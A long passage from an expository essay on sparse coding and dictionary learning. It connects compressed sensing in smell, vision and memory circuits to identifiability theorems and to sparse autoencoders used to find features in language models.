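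Recordings from the cortex complicate the idea of one neuron per odorant. Penker, Licht and colleagues (2020), in *Mixture Coding and Segmentation in the Anterior Piriform Cortex*, found that a normalization model explained well how neurons in untrained mice responded to mixtures. In such a model, the total activity evoked by a mixture scales down each component's contribution. By contrast, a neuron that signalled the amount of one odorant, as in exact recovery, would respond the same way whatever else was in the mixture.

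### A circuit that solves the LASSO

L1 minimization doesn't require a computer running a linear program. In *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* (2008), Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen described a network that settles on a solution. It has one unit per variable. Unit i has an internal state uᵢ and an output ŝᵢ, its current estimate of variable i. The output is the internal state moved towards zero by a threshold λ, or zero if the state lies within λ of zero. With directions of length 1, the internal state changes at a rate proportional to

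(aᵢ · x) − uᵢ − (the sum over all other variables j of (aᵢ · aⱼ)ŝⱼ)

The first term drives the unit according to how well its direction matches the activity, and the second makes its state decay. Through the third term, active units suppress units whose directions overlap positively with their own and excite those with negative overlap. This removes the interference the active units cause. Units below threshold send no signals, so only active units compete.

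Suppose red is fully active in the colour code, so that x = (1, 0), and λ is 0.1. The green and blue units each receive an input of −1/2, and their states at first move towards it. The red unit's state rises to 1, and its output of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the input of each of the other two. Their states settle at −0.05, which is smaller in size than the threshold, so the network returns (0.9, 0, 0), the same answer as the LASSO. In general, when the network stops changing, the difference between a unit's state and its output equals the dot product of its direction with the part of the activity that the estimates don't explain. This difference has size λ for active units and at most λ for the rest, which is the condition for a minimum of the LASSO.

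The network needs a lot of precise wiring, because each connection between two units has to match the overlap of their directions, and 10,000 odorants make about 50 million pairs. Zhang and Sharpee raise two further objections. The network needs time to settle, and in one such model of the locust brain, by Tootoonian and Lengyel, reconstruction fails when half of the glomeruli are disabled. But mice engineered so that a single odorant, acetophenone, activated half of their glomeruli could still readily detect other odours in its presence.

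The damage experiments are evidence against a decoder that relies on every glomerulus, but not against L1 minimization in general. If a decoder could ignore the stuck glomeruli, a mouse would still have about 500 useful ones, enough to recover about 90 odorants at the typical boundary. Zhang and Sharpee's model is robust in the same way, since glomeruli that are always on no longer rule out any odorants.

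The retina has about 150 million light receptors but only 1.5 million output neurons. Struck by this reduction, Barranca, Kovačič and colleagues (2014, *Sparsity and Compressed Coding in Sensory Systems*) simulated spiking neurons with ten times fewer outputs than inputs. They derived an approximately linear relation between the image and the firing rates, then used L1 minimization to reconstruct recognizable images from about a tenth of a second of activity. Because they ran the minimization outside the simulated network, their result supports the idea that the retina preserves enough information for sparse recovery, but not that the neurons receiving its output perform it.

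### Remembering more inputs than there are neurons

A recurrent network, whose neurons feed back to one another, can treat its own past as the list of variables. Suppose that at each step the activity is the old activity multiplied by a matrix W, plus the new input s multiplied by a fixed direction v:

xₜ = Wxₜ₋₁ + vsₜ

Writing the old activity in terms of still older activity, again and again, gives

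xₜ = vsₜ + Wvsₜ₋₁ + W²vsₜ₋₂ + …

This is again x = As, where the variables are the inputs at successive times and their directions are v, Wv, W²v and so on. If W rotates the activity of two neurons by 120 degrees at each step, and v is (1, 0), the latest three inputs lie along the three arrows of the colour code. The activity of the two neurons then determines all three inputs, provided that none is negative, at most two are above zero and there were no earlier inputs. An input from three steps back would lie along the same arrow as the current one, and the two would add together.

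Ganguli and Sompolinsky analysed large networks of this kind in *Short-Term Memory in Neuronal Networks Through Dynamical Compressed Sensing* (2010). Earlier work had shown that with Gaussian inputs, a linear network's memory can't last for more steps than the network has neurons. They found that it can last longer if the inputs are sparse and W is proportional to a high-dimensional rotation. A chain, in which each neuron passes its value to the next, doesn't benefit from sparsity, because it holds the last M inputs exactly and loses everything older. A rotation spreads each input over all the neurons and keeps its size. The network still has to shrink its activity slightly at each step, because otherwise old inputs would pile up until too many variables were active.

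Suppose a network has 500 neurons and its inputs are nonzero 1% of the time. If the directions behaved like random ones and older inputs left no trace, the typical L1 boundary would allow the network to hold about 8,200 past inputs, or 16 per neuron. Noise and traces of older inputs would reduce this number. The result also concerns what the activity determines, and another circuit would have to decode it. Barranca and colleagues describe the finding as a suggestion about theoretical capacity, and it is not a measurement of any animal's memory.

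### Learning from a subsampled signal

The decoders described so far use a known encoding matrix. Isely and colleagues asked whether a brain region could learn to interpret input from a narrow bundle of axons without being given that matrix. In their model, the receiving region applies dictionary learning to the compressed input, without access to the original signals. It finds sparse values that approximate each input using its current directions, then adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeats.

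They tested this on artificial images of 16 by 16 pixels, each the sum of eight patterns (K = 8) from a set of 256 (N = 256), and passed each image through 128 random measurements (M = 128). With a standard set of wave patterns, the learned code had exactly the right eight units active for 95.4% of the images, and for all of them after the researchers removed very small values. L1 minimization with known random directions would need only about 37 measurements for this, far fewer than the 128 they used. A decoder given the true patterns was far more accurate than the learned code on clean data, but the two were almost equally accurate over a broad range of noise levels.

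To check the result, Isely and colleagues had to correlate the learned codes with 10,000 uncompressed images, much as physiologists relate a neuron's responses to the stimuli they present. The receiving region can't do this, so many different sets of original patterns are consistent with what it has learned. It recovers which variables are active and how strongly, but not what they look like at the source. The researchers argue that this is enough for communication between regions. Uniqueness theorems about learned dictionaries address whether the learned variables have to be the true ones.

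Isely and colleagues relate their model to an experiment that rerouted nerve fibres from the retina to the auditory thalamus in newborn animals. Cells in the auditory cortex then developed properties typical of visual cortex, which is consistent with a region that learns from whatever input it receives. The model also predicts that neurons with long-range axons fire less sparsely than neurons with only local connections, a hypothesis they left for experimenters to test.

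### Does an animal need every variable?

An animal rarely needs a full list of the odorants in the air. It may need to know whether to approach or retreat, or whether one particular odorant is present. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make this point about their own decoder, which they used to show that the receptors carry enough information to recover such a list, not to describe what a fly does. They found no evidence that Kenyon cells represent the composition of an odour. In Zhang and Sharpee's model, Kenyon cells do represent it, and the two cite locust cells that respond to an odorant and often also to mixtures that contain it.

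Their simulations show useful behaviour without recovery. They labelled random mixtures as attractive or unpleasant and trained a linear classifier on simulated Kenyon cells, each with inputs from eight randomly chosen glomeruli. Using any 150 of these cells, the classifier sorted 230 mixtures almost perfectly. Each mixture had 25 components, but the fly data covered only 24 receptor types. Any 25 directions in 24 dimensions are linearly dependent, so no decoder could have recovered the amount of each odorant.

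Fernández del Castillo and colleagues argue that the early stages of smell should preserve as much information as they can, even if later stages discard most of it. Which information matters depends on the situation, and the rest of the brain has access only to what passes through the glomeruli. This argument supports preserving information, which an animal can do without ever computing the full list of odorants.

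Sparsity can also be useful without a decoder, since a code that satisfies restricted isometry keeps different sparse odours apart and similar ones close together. An animal could then extend what it has learned about one odour to similar odours by comparing activity patterns directly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested how well simulated receptors with the statistics of the fly's preserve the distances between odours, using odours that each contained about 50 of 1,000 possible odorants. The distances became less distorted as they added receptors, and most of the improvement came by about 150 receptors. The distortion grew when they made the receptors' responses more alike.

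The mice in the mixture experiments fall between these cases. To be able to learn any target, an animal needs a neural population that encodes every odorant well enough for some decoder to read it. But it only has to learn the decoder for its current target, which requires one probe at a time and not a network of 10,000 competing units. The classifier's task was easier still, because it only had to separate the 230 mixtures it was given.

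## Can the code be learned from the activity alone?

The recovery theorems assume that the decoder has the encoding matrix A. The receiving brain region in Isely and colleagues' model does not have it, and neither does a researcher who records activations in a trained network. Both must estimate the directions and the variable values together from a collection of activities alone. This problem is called dictionary learning, and a candidate set of directions is called a dictionary.

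### Many dictionaries fit the same activity

Without further assumptions the problem has no single answer. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, any invertible N-by-N matrix R gives

x = As = (AR)(R⁻¹s)

The columns of AR are a new set of directions, R⁻¹s is a new set of variable values, and together they produce the same activity. In the colour code, for example, we can keep the red and blue directions and replace green's direction (−1/2, √3/2) with (0, √3), which is a₁ + 2a₂. Green at full strength then becomes 1/2 of the new variable and −1/2 of red. Every other colour can be translated in a similar way, so no recording of the two neurons could show which dictionary is the true one. A dictionary made of the two neuron axes also fits every activity, so the activity alone does not even show that there are more variables than neurons.

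Assuming that the variables are sparse narrows the choice of directions. If only one primary is ever active at a time, the original directions can represent every activity pattern with one variable, whereas the remixed ones need two for green. An observer who assumes K = 1 can therefore reject the remixed directions. The order and scale of the directions remain undetermined, because reordering the directions along with their variables, or doubling a direction and halving its variable, leaves the activity unchanged. Identifiability always means uniqueness up to reordering and rescaling.

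Learning the code from activity alone requires a limit on the number of directions as well as sparsity. Without that limit, a dictionary could have a separate direction for every observed activity pattern and represent each pattern with a single active variable, which would reveal nothing about the code.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that training a network for classification leaves the same ambiguity, because the network recovers the variables behind its data only up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding then has to undo that transformation. They concede that it is somewhat controversial to assume the data came from a set of true variables. The uniqueness theorems also start from this assumption, and prove that if one sparse code produced the activity, no other sparse code fits it.

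### When only one dictionary fits

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that every activity comes from a K-sparse setting and that A satisfies the spark condition, so someone who knew A could recover every such setting. An observer might find another set of N directions, B, that also reproduces every activity exactly with at most K active variables. Hillar and Sommer ask how much data would guarantee that B is the same as A up to order and scale.

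For K = 1, N activities are enough, one for each variable on its own. Each activity is a multiple of one column of A. It must also be a multiple of one column of B, since only one variable can be active under B as well. So every column of A lies along some column of B. Two columns of A cannot lie along the same column of B, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. Both matrices have N columns, so their columns match one to one. In the colour code, one pure red, one pure green and one pure blue activity determine all three directions.

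For K = 2, the activities produced by a given pair of variables fill a plane. Dictionary B has only a limited number of pairs, so if enough activities come from the same true pair, at least two of them must also share a pair in B, and the two dictionaries then share that plane. The plane of variables 1 and 2 meets the plane of variables 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of variable 1. For larger K, the proof repeatedly intersects larger spaces in the same way. It works only if the active sets vary, because a variable's direction can be identified when the variable is active alongside different variables.

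The theorems assume a very large amount of data. Hillar and Sommer constructed a set of K-sparse settings that works for every matrix satisfying the spark condition. Its size is K times the square of the number of possible active sets, which is about 7 × 10⁴⁷ for N = 1,000 and K = 10. If the values are random and the matrix is fixed beforehand, K + 1 settings for each active set are enough with probability one, but the total is still 3 × 10²⁴. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. For Isely and colleagues' simulation, which had 256 patterns with eight active, the second theorem's bound is almost 4 × 10¹⁵ images, but the simulation learned the code successfully from far fewer. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that experiments suggest fewer settings are needed.

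Real data are also unlikely to contain every possible combination of K variables. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that a few active sets can be enough. For each variable, the sets that contain it must have no other variable in common. Placing the variables in a circle and using every run of K neighbours meets this condition with N sets. If N = K², the variables can be arranged in a square grid, and its rows and columns are enough. For 10,000 variables with 100 active, that is 200 sets. The proof still requires an enormous number of activities from each set, although in simulations with small codes a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough. Garfinkle and Hillar left open how many are necessary.

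Their theorem also covers noise and a wrong guess about N. With noisy activity, the error in each recovered direction is at most proportional to the noise, provided that the noise is small enough. A dictionary with fewer than N directions cannot fit the data at all. If it has N′ directions, more than the true number, and each variable occurs in r of the active sets, at least

N − (r − 1)(N′ − N)

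of the true directions still appear in it. In a 10-by-10 grid each variable occurs in one row and one column, so r = 2. An observer who uses 110 directions for the 100 variables is then guaranteed to find at least 90 of them.

The activity can determine the directions without determining the values. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, five variables each have their own neuron, and the direction of a sixth, a₆, is the sum a₁ + a₃ + a₅ of the directions of variables 1, 3 and 5. If the variables occur only in neighbouring pairs around a circle of six, the activity fixes all six directions. But a₁ + a₃ equals a₆ − a₅, so if variables 1 and 3 ever became active together, even an observer who knew every direction could not distinguish their activity from that of variable 6 with a negative amount of variable 5. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction for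 trained networks, and proves that learning the same dictionary every time does not by itself make the sparse values identifiable.

Isely and colleagues' model raised the question of whether the receiving region has to learn the true variables. These theorems show that, if their conditions hold, any learning rule that reproduces the compressed input with a sparse code recovers the sender's variables. When patches of natural images were compressed to half their size, the learned directions looked random, but correlating the learned values with the original patches produced the localized, oriented stripes that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. Hillar and Sommer also cite recordings from the hippocampus of navigating rats, where each electrode picks up a mixture of many neurons. From these recordings, dictionary learning extracted components that each respond to one place and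 together cover the rat's whole environment.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

Uniqueness means that only one dictionary fits, not that a learning procedure will find it. The standard objective adds up the LASSO's cost over all observed activities and minimizes it over the directions as well as the values:

sum over activities of ½|x − Wŝ|² + λ(|ŝ₁| + |ŝ₂| + …)

Here W is the estimated dictionary, ŝ is the list of estimated values for one activity, and every column of W must have length at most 1. Without this limit, one could double the columns and halve the values, which would halve the penalty and leave the fit unchanged. The classical procedure alternates between estimating the values and estimating the columns, as the receiving region in Isely and colleagues' model did. Each step is a convex problem, but estimating both together is not, so different starting points can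 lead to different dictionaries.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the LASSO with a single-step encoder. In the version described in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), the network first subtracts a learned offset from the activation x. Each unit then takes the dot product of the result with its own direction, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. To rebuild the activation, the network multiplies each unit's direction by the unit's value and a learned scale, sums the results and adds the offset back. Training adjusts the directions, biases, scales and offset by gradient descent to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. Researchers then interpret each unit as a feature and its direction as that feature's direction.

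Something has to keep most units at zero. Otherwise an autoencoder with twice as many units as there are neurons could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each neuron one unit for its positive values and one for its negative values. There are several ways to do this:

- An L1 penalty, like the λ term above, makes active units expensive. It also makes their values too small, as the LASSO does.
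- A TopK rule keeps only the K largest units for each activation. It avoids the shrinkage, but the analyst has to choose K.
- Chen and colleagues' own method adjusts each unit's bias until the unit is active on a target share of the inputs, with different targets for different groups of units.

### When does an autoencoder find the true features?

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an autoencoder with a ReLU, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that the true features are independent and never negative, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. They proved that as the chance of a feature being active goes to zero, the true directions minimize the reconstruction error and the units return the true values. In that limit, two or more features are almost never active at once.

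When features are denser, the units can return wrong values even if their directions are right. In the paper's colour code, for example, the setting (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) comes out as (0.3, 0, 0). This is not a fair test of the autoencoder, because no decoder could identify a setting with all three variables active. But the units also return the wrong values for red and green at full strength, which a better decoder recovers exactly.

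Cui and colleagues also state that in the sparse limit the true directions are the only minimum, as long as the autoencoder has exactly as many units as there are features. This cannot be right in every case they allow. Put four features on two neurons, in two opposite pairs along the axes. Four units along the diagonals also rebuild every activation exactly, using two units for each feature:

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

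Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, and only a preference for fewer active units would favour the true one. The condition on the directions is also restrictive, since at most 2M directions in M dimensions can have no positive dot products with one another. The paper's simulation used 200 features in 20 dimensions, well beyond the limit of 40. In that simulation, the average number of true features that activate a given unit fell as the features became sparser. This is the direction the theory predicts, but it is a weaker result than exact recovery.

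Chen and colleagues keep a sparsity limit and add further conditions. Each input has at most a fixed, small number of active features, none of them negative, and each feature is reasonably strong on average when present. The directions must be nearly perpendicular. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√N. Under these conditions the data determine the directions up to order, scale and splitting, where splitting means that several learned directions combine to make one true direction. An autoencoder with more units can therefore learn more features and still be correct up to splitting. The guarantee only compares dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions, whereas Hillar and Sommer allow any alternative dictionary that has N directions and is sparse enough.

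The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 10,000 features, no feature may be present in 1% or more of another's appearances. "Christmas" and "December", a pair that Prieto and colleagues found in text, would surely violate this limit. Uniqueness does not require meeting the limit, however. In Garfinkle and Hillar's 10-by-10 grid, if rows and columns are equally common, each variable appears with each other member of its row half of the time, far above the 10% limit for 100 variables. The directions are still identifiable with enough data.

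The limit does matter for training. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method recovers all the true features when the directions are random and the data satisfy the conditions. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 units on simulated data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active per input. Recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

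An autoencoder could fail in practice because of its one-step encoder or because of the directions it learned, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these separately using simulated data. Given the true directions, an iterative LASSO solver recovered the features almost perfectly, even for combinations absent from the training data. Given the directions an autoencoder had learned, the solver did no better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. The classical alternating procedure learned better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many. The activity in these simulations therefore contained enough information to recover the features if the directions were known, but the directions were difficult to learn.

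### A wrong assumption about sparsity

The analyst has to choose how many of the autoencoder's units may be active per input, and this choice affects which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions on two neurons, so there is no superposition. Each feature is either on or off, and is on 10% of the time. The analyst trains an autoencoder with two units but allows only one to be active per input.

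When both features are on, a single unit has to rebuild their sum. The error is smallest if one unit keeps its correct direction and the other tilts towards it, by an angle φ with

tan 2φ = 2b/a

where b is the probability that both features are on and a is the probability that a given one is on alone. If the features are independent, b is 0.01 and a is 0.09, and the tilt is about 6 degrees. If each feature accompanies the other half of the time, both probabilities are 0.05 and the tilt is about 32 degrees. The second unit is then a mixture of the two features, and more data would not correct it.

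If the analyst allows two active units instead, the true directions rebuild every activation exactly. But any other pair of non-parallel directions does too, if values can be negative. The colour code has the same problem. With a limit of two active variables, any three arrows fit all the data as long as two of them are not parallel, because two non-parallel arrows can reach every point in the plane.

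Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Sparse but Wrong* that sparse autoencoders learn incorrect features when the number of active units is incorrect.

Sometimes the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one. Suppose one feature is "animal" and another is "whale", which never occurs without "animal". The true code needs two active features for a whale. A dictionary with one direction for "animal but not whale" and another for "animal and whale" represents every input without error using only one active unit, so any method that rewards sparsity will favor it. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition is not met here because every active set that contains "whale" also contains "animal", so the direction of "whale" never appears on its own in the data.

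### Different seeds and random directions

An autoencoder's training starts from random directions set by a number called the seed. If the data determined the dictionary and training always found it, two runs that differed only in the seed would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that they often did not. In two runs with 131,000 units on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. Autoencoders with a TopK rule were more sensitive to the seed than those with an L1 penalty.

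Chen and colleagues found the same order in their experiment. They trained autoencoders with about 66,000 units on one layer of another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it processed computer code, and ran each method with three seeds. They counted a unit as reproduced if both other runs contained a unit whose direction had a cosine above a threshold with its own, and they varied the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. TopK was the least consistent. The L1 penalty was the most consistent in three of four comparisons, and their own method was the most consistent in the fourth. These comparisons covered only the most strongly or most selectively active units, between about 30 and 200 of the 66,000, so they provide little evidence about the rest.

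Seeds may disagree because several dictionaries fit the data about equally well, or because one is best and training stops short of it. The experiments don't distinguish between these causes. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the dictionary is correct, because every run on the "animal" and "whale" data would favour the same wrong one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines near-identifiability as stability, meaning that repeated training on the same distribution gives nearly the same dictionary and values. Stability is useful because it can be measured without knowing the true features, but for the same reason it cannot confirm that the learned features are correct.

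The usual scores for learned features have a similar weakness. One common test measures how well a description in words predicts when a unit is active, and another measures how an edit along the unit's direction changes the network's output. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

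Random directions are very unlikely to be near the true ones. In 1,000 dimensions, the closest of 66,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given feature's direction, far below the 0.6 to 0.9 that Chen and colleagues required for a match. A unit can therefore respond to inputs that people find easy to describe even if its direction matches no feature in the network. Tests of this kind can show that a unit is useful for prediction or editing, but a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own dictionary.

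## Do the features of trained networks meet the conditions?

The recovery theorems apply to a trained network if four conditions hold. Each activation must be a weighted sum of feature directions plus some noise. The noise must be small. Only a few features may be active on any one input. The directions must map different sparse patterns to clearly different activations. Researchers who train a small network on artificial data choose the features themselves, so they can check all four conditions. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the evidence for language models is indirect, and much of it comes from sparse autoencoders.

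### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out when features share dimensions. They drew N feature values at random, each of them zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compressed these values to M neurons and then estimated them as

ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b), where x = As

So each feature's direction was also its probe, and b added a constant to each reading. Training adjusted A and b to reduce the squared errors, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to it.

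With five features on two neurons, the result depended on p. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 10%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more than M features, because every overlap between directions adds error. The ReLU removes part of that error when a single feature is active by setting negative readings to zero. With a negative b, it also sets small positive readings to zero.

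Two features on one neuron are enough to calculate where the change happens. The network can keep only one feature, or put the two on opposite ends of the axis. Let the second feature have r times the importance of the first, with r at most 1. Keeping the first and always guessing the average for the second costs r(p/3 − p²/4). Opposite ends (with b at zero) cost nothing unless both features are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the cost is (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing the neuron is therefore better if

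p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

The second feature is worth storing only if it is active less than 57% of the time when the two features are equally important, or less than 16% when it is a tenth as important. Elhage and colleagues drew diagrams of these regions, with sparsity on one axis and relative importance on the other, and trained ten networks at each point. The networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own, which the researchers compared to a phase change in physics. They had doubts about how much of this would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

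### What later work changed

Besides sparsity and importance, weight decay and network width affect whether features share dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar networks on 1,000 features and varied the weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With strong decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had neurons, but with weak or negative decay they represented nearly all 1,000 on the same data. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks gave some features substantial directions and others almost none, although all the features had the same statistics. The number of represented features rose continuously with width until every feature had a direction.

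The largest change came from correlated features. Prieto and colleagues replaced the independent random values with real text from Wikipedia. Each feature was the presence of one of 10,000 common words in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and they trained the same kind of network on 1.6 million blocks. They knew which words each block contained, so they could check every reading.

With 200 neurons, words with related meanings ended up with similar directions. These clusters weakened at 800 neurons but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They attribute this to weight decay penalising the total squared length of the directions. That total is N when each of N features has a direction of length 1, but only M when the network keeps just the M strongest patterns of correlation, so weight decay favours the correlated arrangement.

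The network reconstructed some words fairly well only when related words were present. In real text, it explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, but almost none when one of these words appeared alone. Related words raise the reconstructed value, and a negative b stops them from causing a false positive when "Beatles" is absent. With 800 neurons, a linear decoder reached a recovery score of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach it.

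Correlations between inputs also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares groups of ten networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each pair of networks, the researchers correlated the angles between features. This correlation was only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, so the arrangements largely differed between networks. It rose to between 0.80 and 0.92 when the inputs followed one overall pattern of correlation.

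### Are activations sums of feature directions?

The evidence that language models encode features linearly comes from many examples. Elhage and colleagues cite word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". They also argue that linear encoding is useful to networks because it lets a neuron in the next layer select a feature in a single step.

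But some features can't be represented by a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Prieto and colleagues offer two explanations for such shapes. The first is that twelve separate month features overlap according to how often the months occur together. In their Wikipedia data, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and these correlations alone produced a circle. The second is that the network has what they call a value-coding feature, which represents a quantity, such as an angle, by its sine and cosine, as in networks trained on modular addition. Only the first explanation requires the features to be correlated in the data, so the two lead to different predictions.

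A network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities shows value coding. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to, explaining 98% of their variance. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the network's embeddings lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing only those directions lowered it to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. The network therefore encodes the coordinates linearly but not sparsely, since every city has a latitude and a longitude.

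The linear model can represent a circular feature as two variables, each with its own direction. These count as two of the K active variables and are always active together, which violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on active sets. The activity can therefore at best determine the plane of the circle, not a particular pair of axes in it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that sparse coding can still help find such higher-dimensional features.

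### How many features are active, and how many exist?

Counting a sparse autoencoder's active units per token (a word or part of a word) doesn't measure K, because the analyst chooses that number. Vompa, for example, set it to 32 for Qwen3-4B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the right number from the autoencoder itself. If a wrong setting makes units blend features, the units' directions should overlap more than necessary. In a simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, the average overlap between learned directions was smallest when the setting was 11. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best setting by this measure was also the one at which the units were best for classifying text.

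One study concludes that most sparse autoencoders in use allow too few active units, which would mean that published counts underestimate K. The evidence for the measure behind this conclusion is still limited, because the simulation used to test it had 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, and so had no superposition. Reconstruction error is no better as a guide. In the same simulation, with the limit set at 5 active units, the true dictionary had an error of 4.88, while a trained but incorrect dictionary had a lower error of 2.73.

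Feature counts have the same weakness, because the number of units in a dictionary is also a setting. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined released dictionaries with 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension, a range that mostly reflects how large a dictionary people decided to train. Vocabulary size is a more independent indication. Liu and colleagues point out that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

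We can still use the bounds to estimate how many active features a layer could support for a given N. In the table, the column for L1 minimization uses the boundary for typical settings with nonnegative values. The last two columns use results Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for on/off features and a one-step ReLU decoder. This decoder can identify the active features in nearly all random settings when their number is at most of order M/log N, and in every setting up to order √M if the directions are as evenly spread as possible. Both columns set the unknown constants to one, so their values are rough.

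| Layer | M | N assumed | L1, typical settings | ReLU, random settings | ReLU, every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 2,048 | 190 | 67 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 640 | 240 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 210 | 170 | 48 |

An error in N matters less than an error in K. Raising N about sixtyfold cuts the L1 limit for Gemma-2-2B to a third. If about 30 features are active per token, Gemma-2-2B is within every limit in the table. If the true number is 300, sparse optimization could recover typical settings for the smaller N but not the larger, and the one-step decoder would probably fail for both. We can't tell from the autoencoder settings which case holds.

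Some features may not be sparse at all. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied autoencoder units that are active on a large share of tokens. These units tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, which an autoencoder with nonnegative units would need to represent a quantity that can take either sign. When the researchers removed these units' directions from the activations and trained new autoencoders, far fewer dense units appeared. The dense units therefore seem to reflect the model's activations rather than an accident of training the autoencoder. A few dense features would not prevent recovery of the sparse ones, because a decoder that knows the dense directions can discard the dimensions they span. With 100 dense features in Gemma-2-2B, it could still look for sparse features in the other 2,204 dimensions.

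### Do the directions keep sparse patterns apart?

Restricted isometry is the natural test here, but checking it directly would mean examining every set of K directions. Borobia and colleagues measured something simpler, the interference that a linear decoder can't avoid. Take a probe that reads its own feature at full strength, and add up its squared dot products with all the other directions. The smallest total that any probe for feature i can achieve is

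1/hᵢ − 1

where hᵢ is the feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. The leverages of all N features always add up to M. In the colour code each of the three is 2/3, so the interference for each is 1/2. If red had one axis to itself and green and blue shared the other, the leverages would be 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the interference 0, 1 and 1. The total would rise from 1.5 to 2. It is lowest when all the leverages are equal.

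Random directions come within 0.05% of that minimum, so being close to it does not show that a trained code is especially efficient. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices, 24 of them autoencoder dictionaries and 16 of them weight matrices from one model's own layers. None came as close as a random code, and their interference exceeded the minimum by 0.6% to 20%. They also calculated how many features can be active before, in the worst case, some feature becomes unreadable, even if the decoder can add a constant to its weighted sum. The released matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random ones. When they trained autoencoders in the same way on a copy of a model with random weights, the excess interference shrank to between 0.4% and 0.7%, so the uneven geometry comes from what the model learned.

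Squared interference that is 20% too high makes the typical overlap only about 10% larger, which would hardly matter in most sparse settings but could matter for particular features with little room for extra interference. The measurements also cover only linear decoders, and the autoencoder dictionaries may not match the model's own directions. Liu and colleagues found that squared overlaps in four families of language models shrink in proportion to 1/M, as they should for crowded directions.

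The average is less informative if overlapping features also tend to be active together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the point by Hinton and colleagues that overlap between related concepts lets a network generalise from one to another. But overlap also makes recovery harder. Two directions at right angles with length 1 are 1.41 apart, while two with a dot product of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart, so about a third as much noise is enough to confuse them. Donoho and Tanner's boundary assumes that which features are active is unrelated to their directions. This assumption fails in a network that gives related words similar directions, because text about one subject activates features whose directions are close together.

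The training loss can matter more than any of this. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, and the number of active features that a linear rule could handle in the worst case fell to one. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, stayed within 0.02% of the minimum, and the worst-case number rose to about 10 at 400 neurons.

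### What the dictionary leaves out

A reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder is never exact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders with 16,384 units for each of 26 layers. It had to add back an error term, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, to keep the model's outputs unchanged. Qwen3-4B's predictions got worse when Vompa left this term out. The error may contain features that the dictionary lacks, features that are not single directions, or many small values, and the autoencoder doesn't show which.

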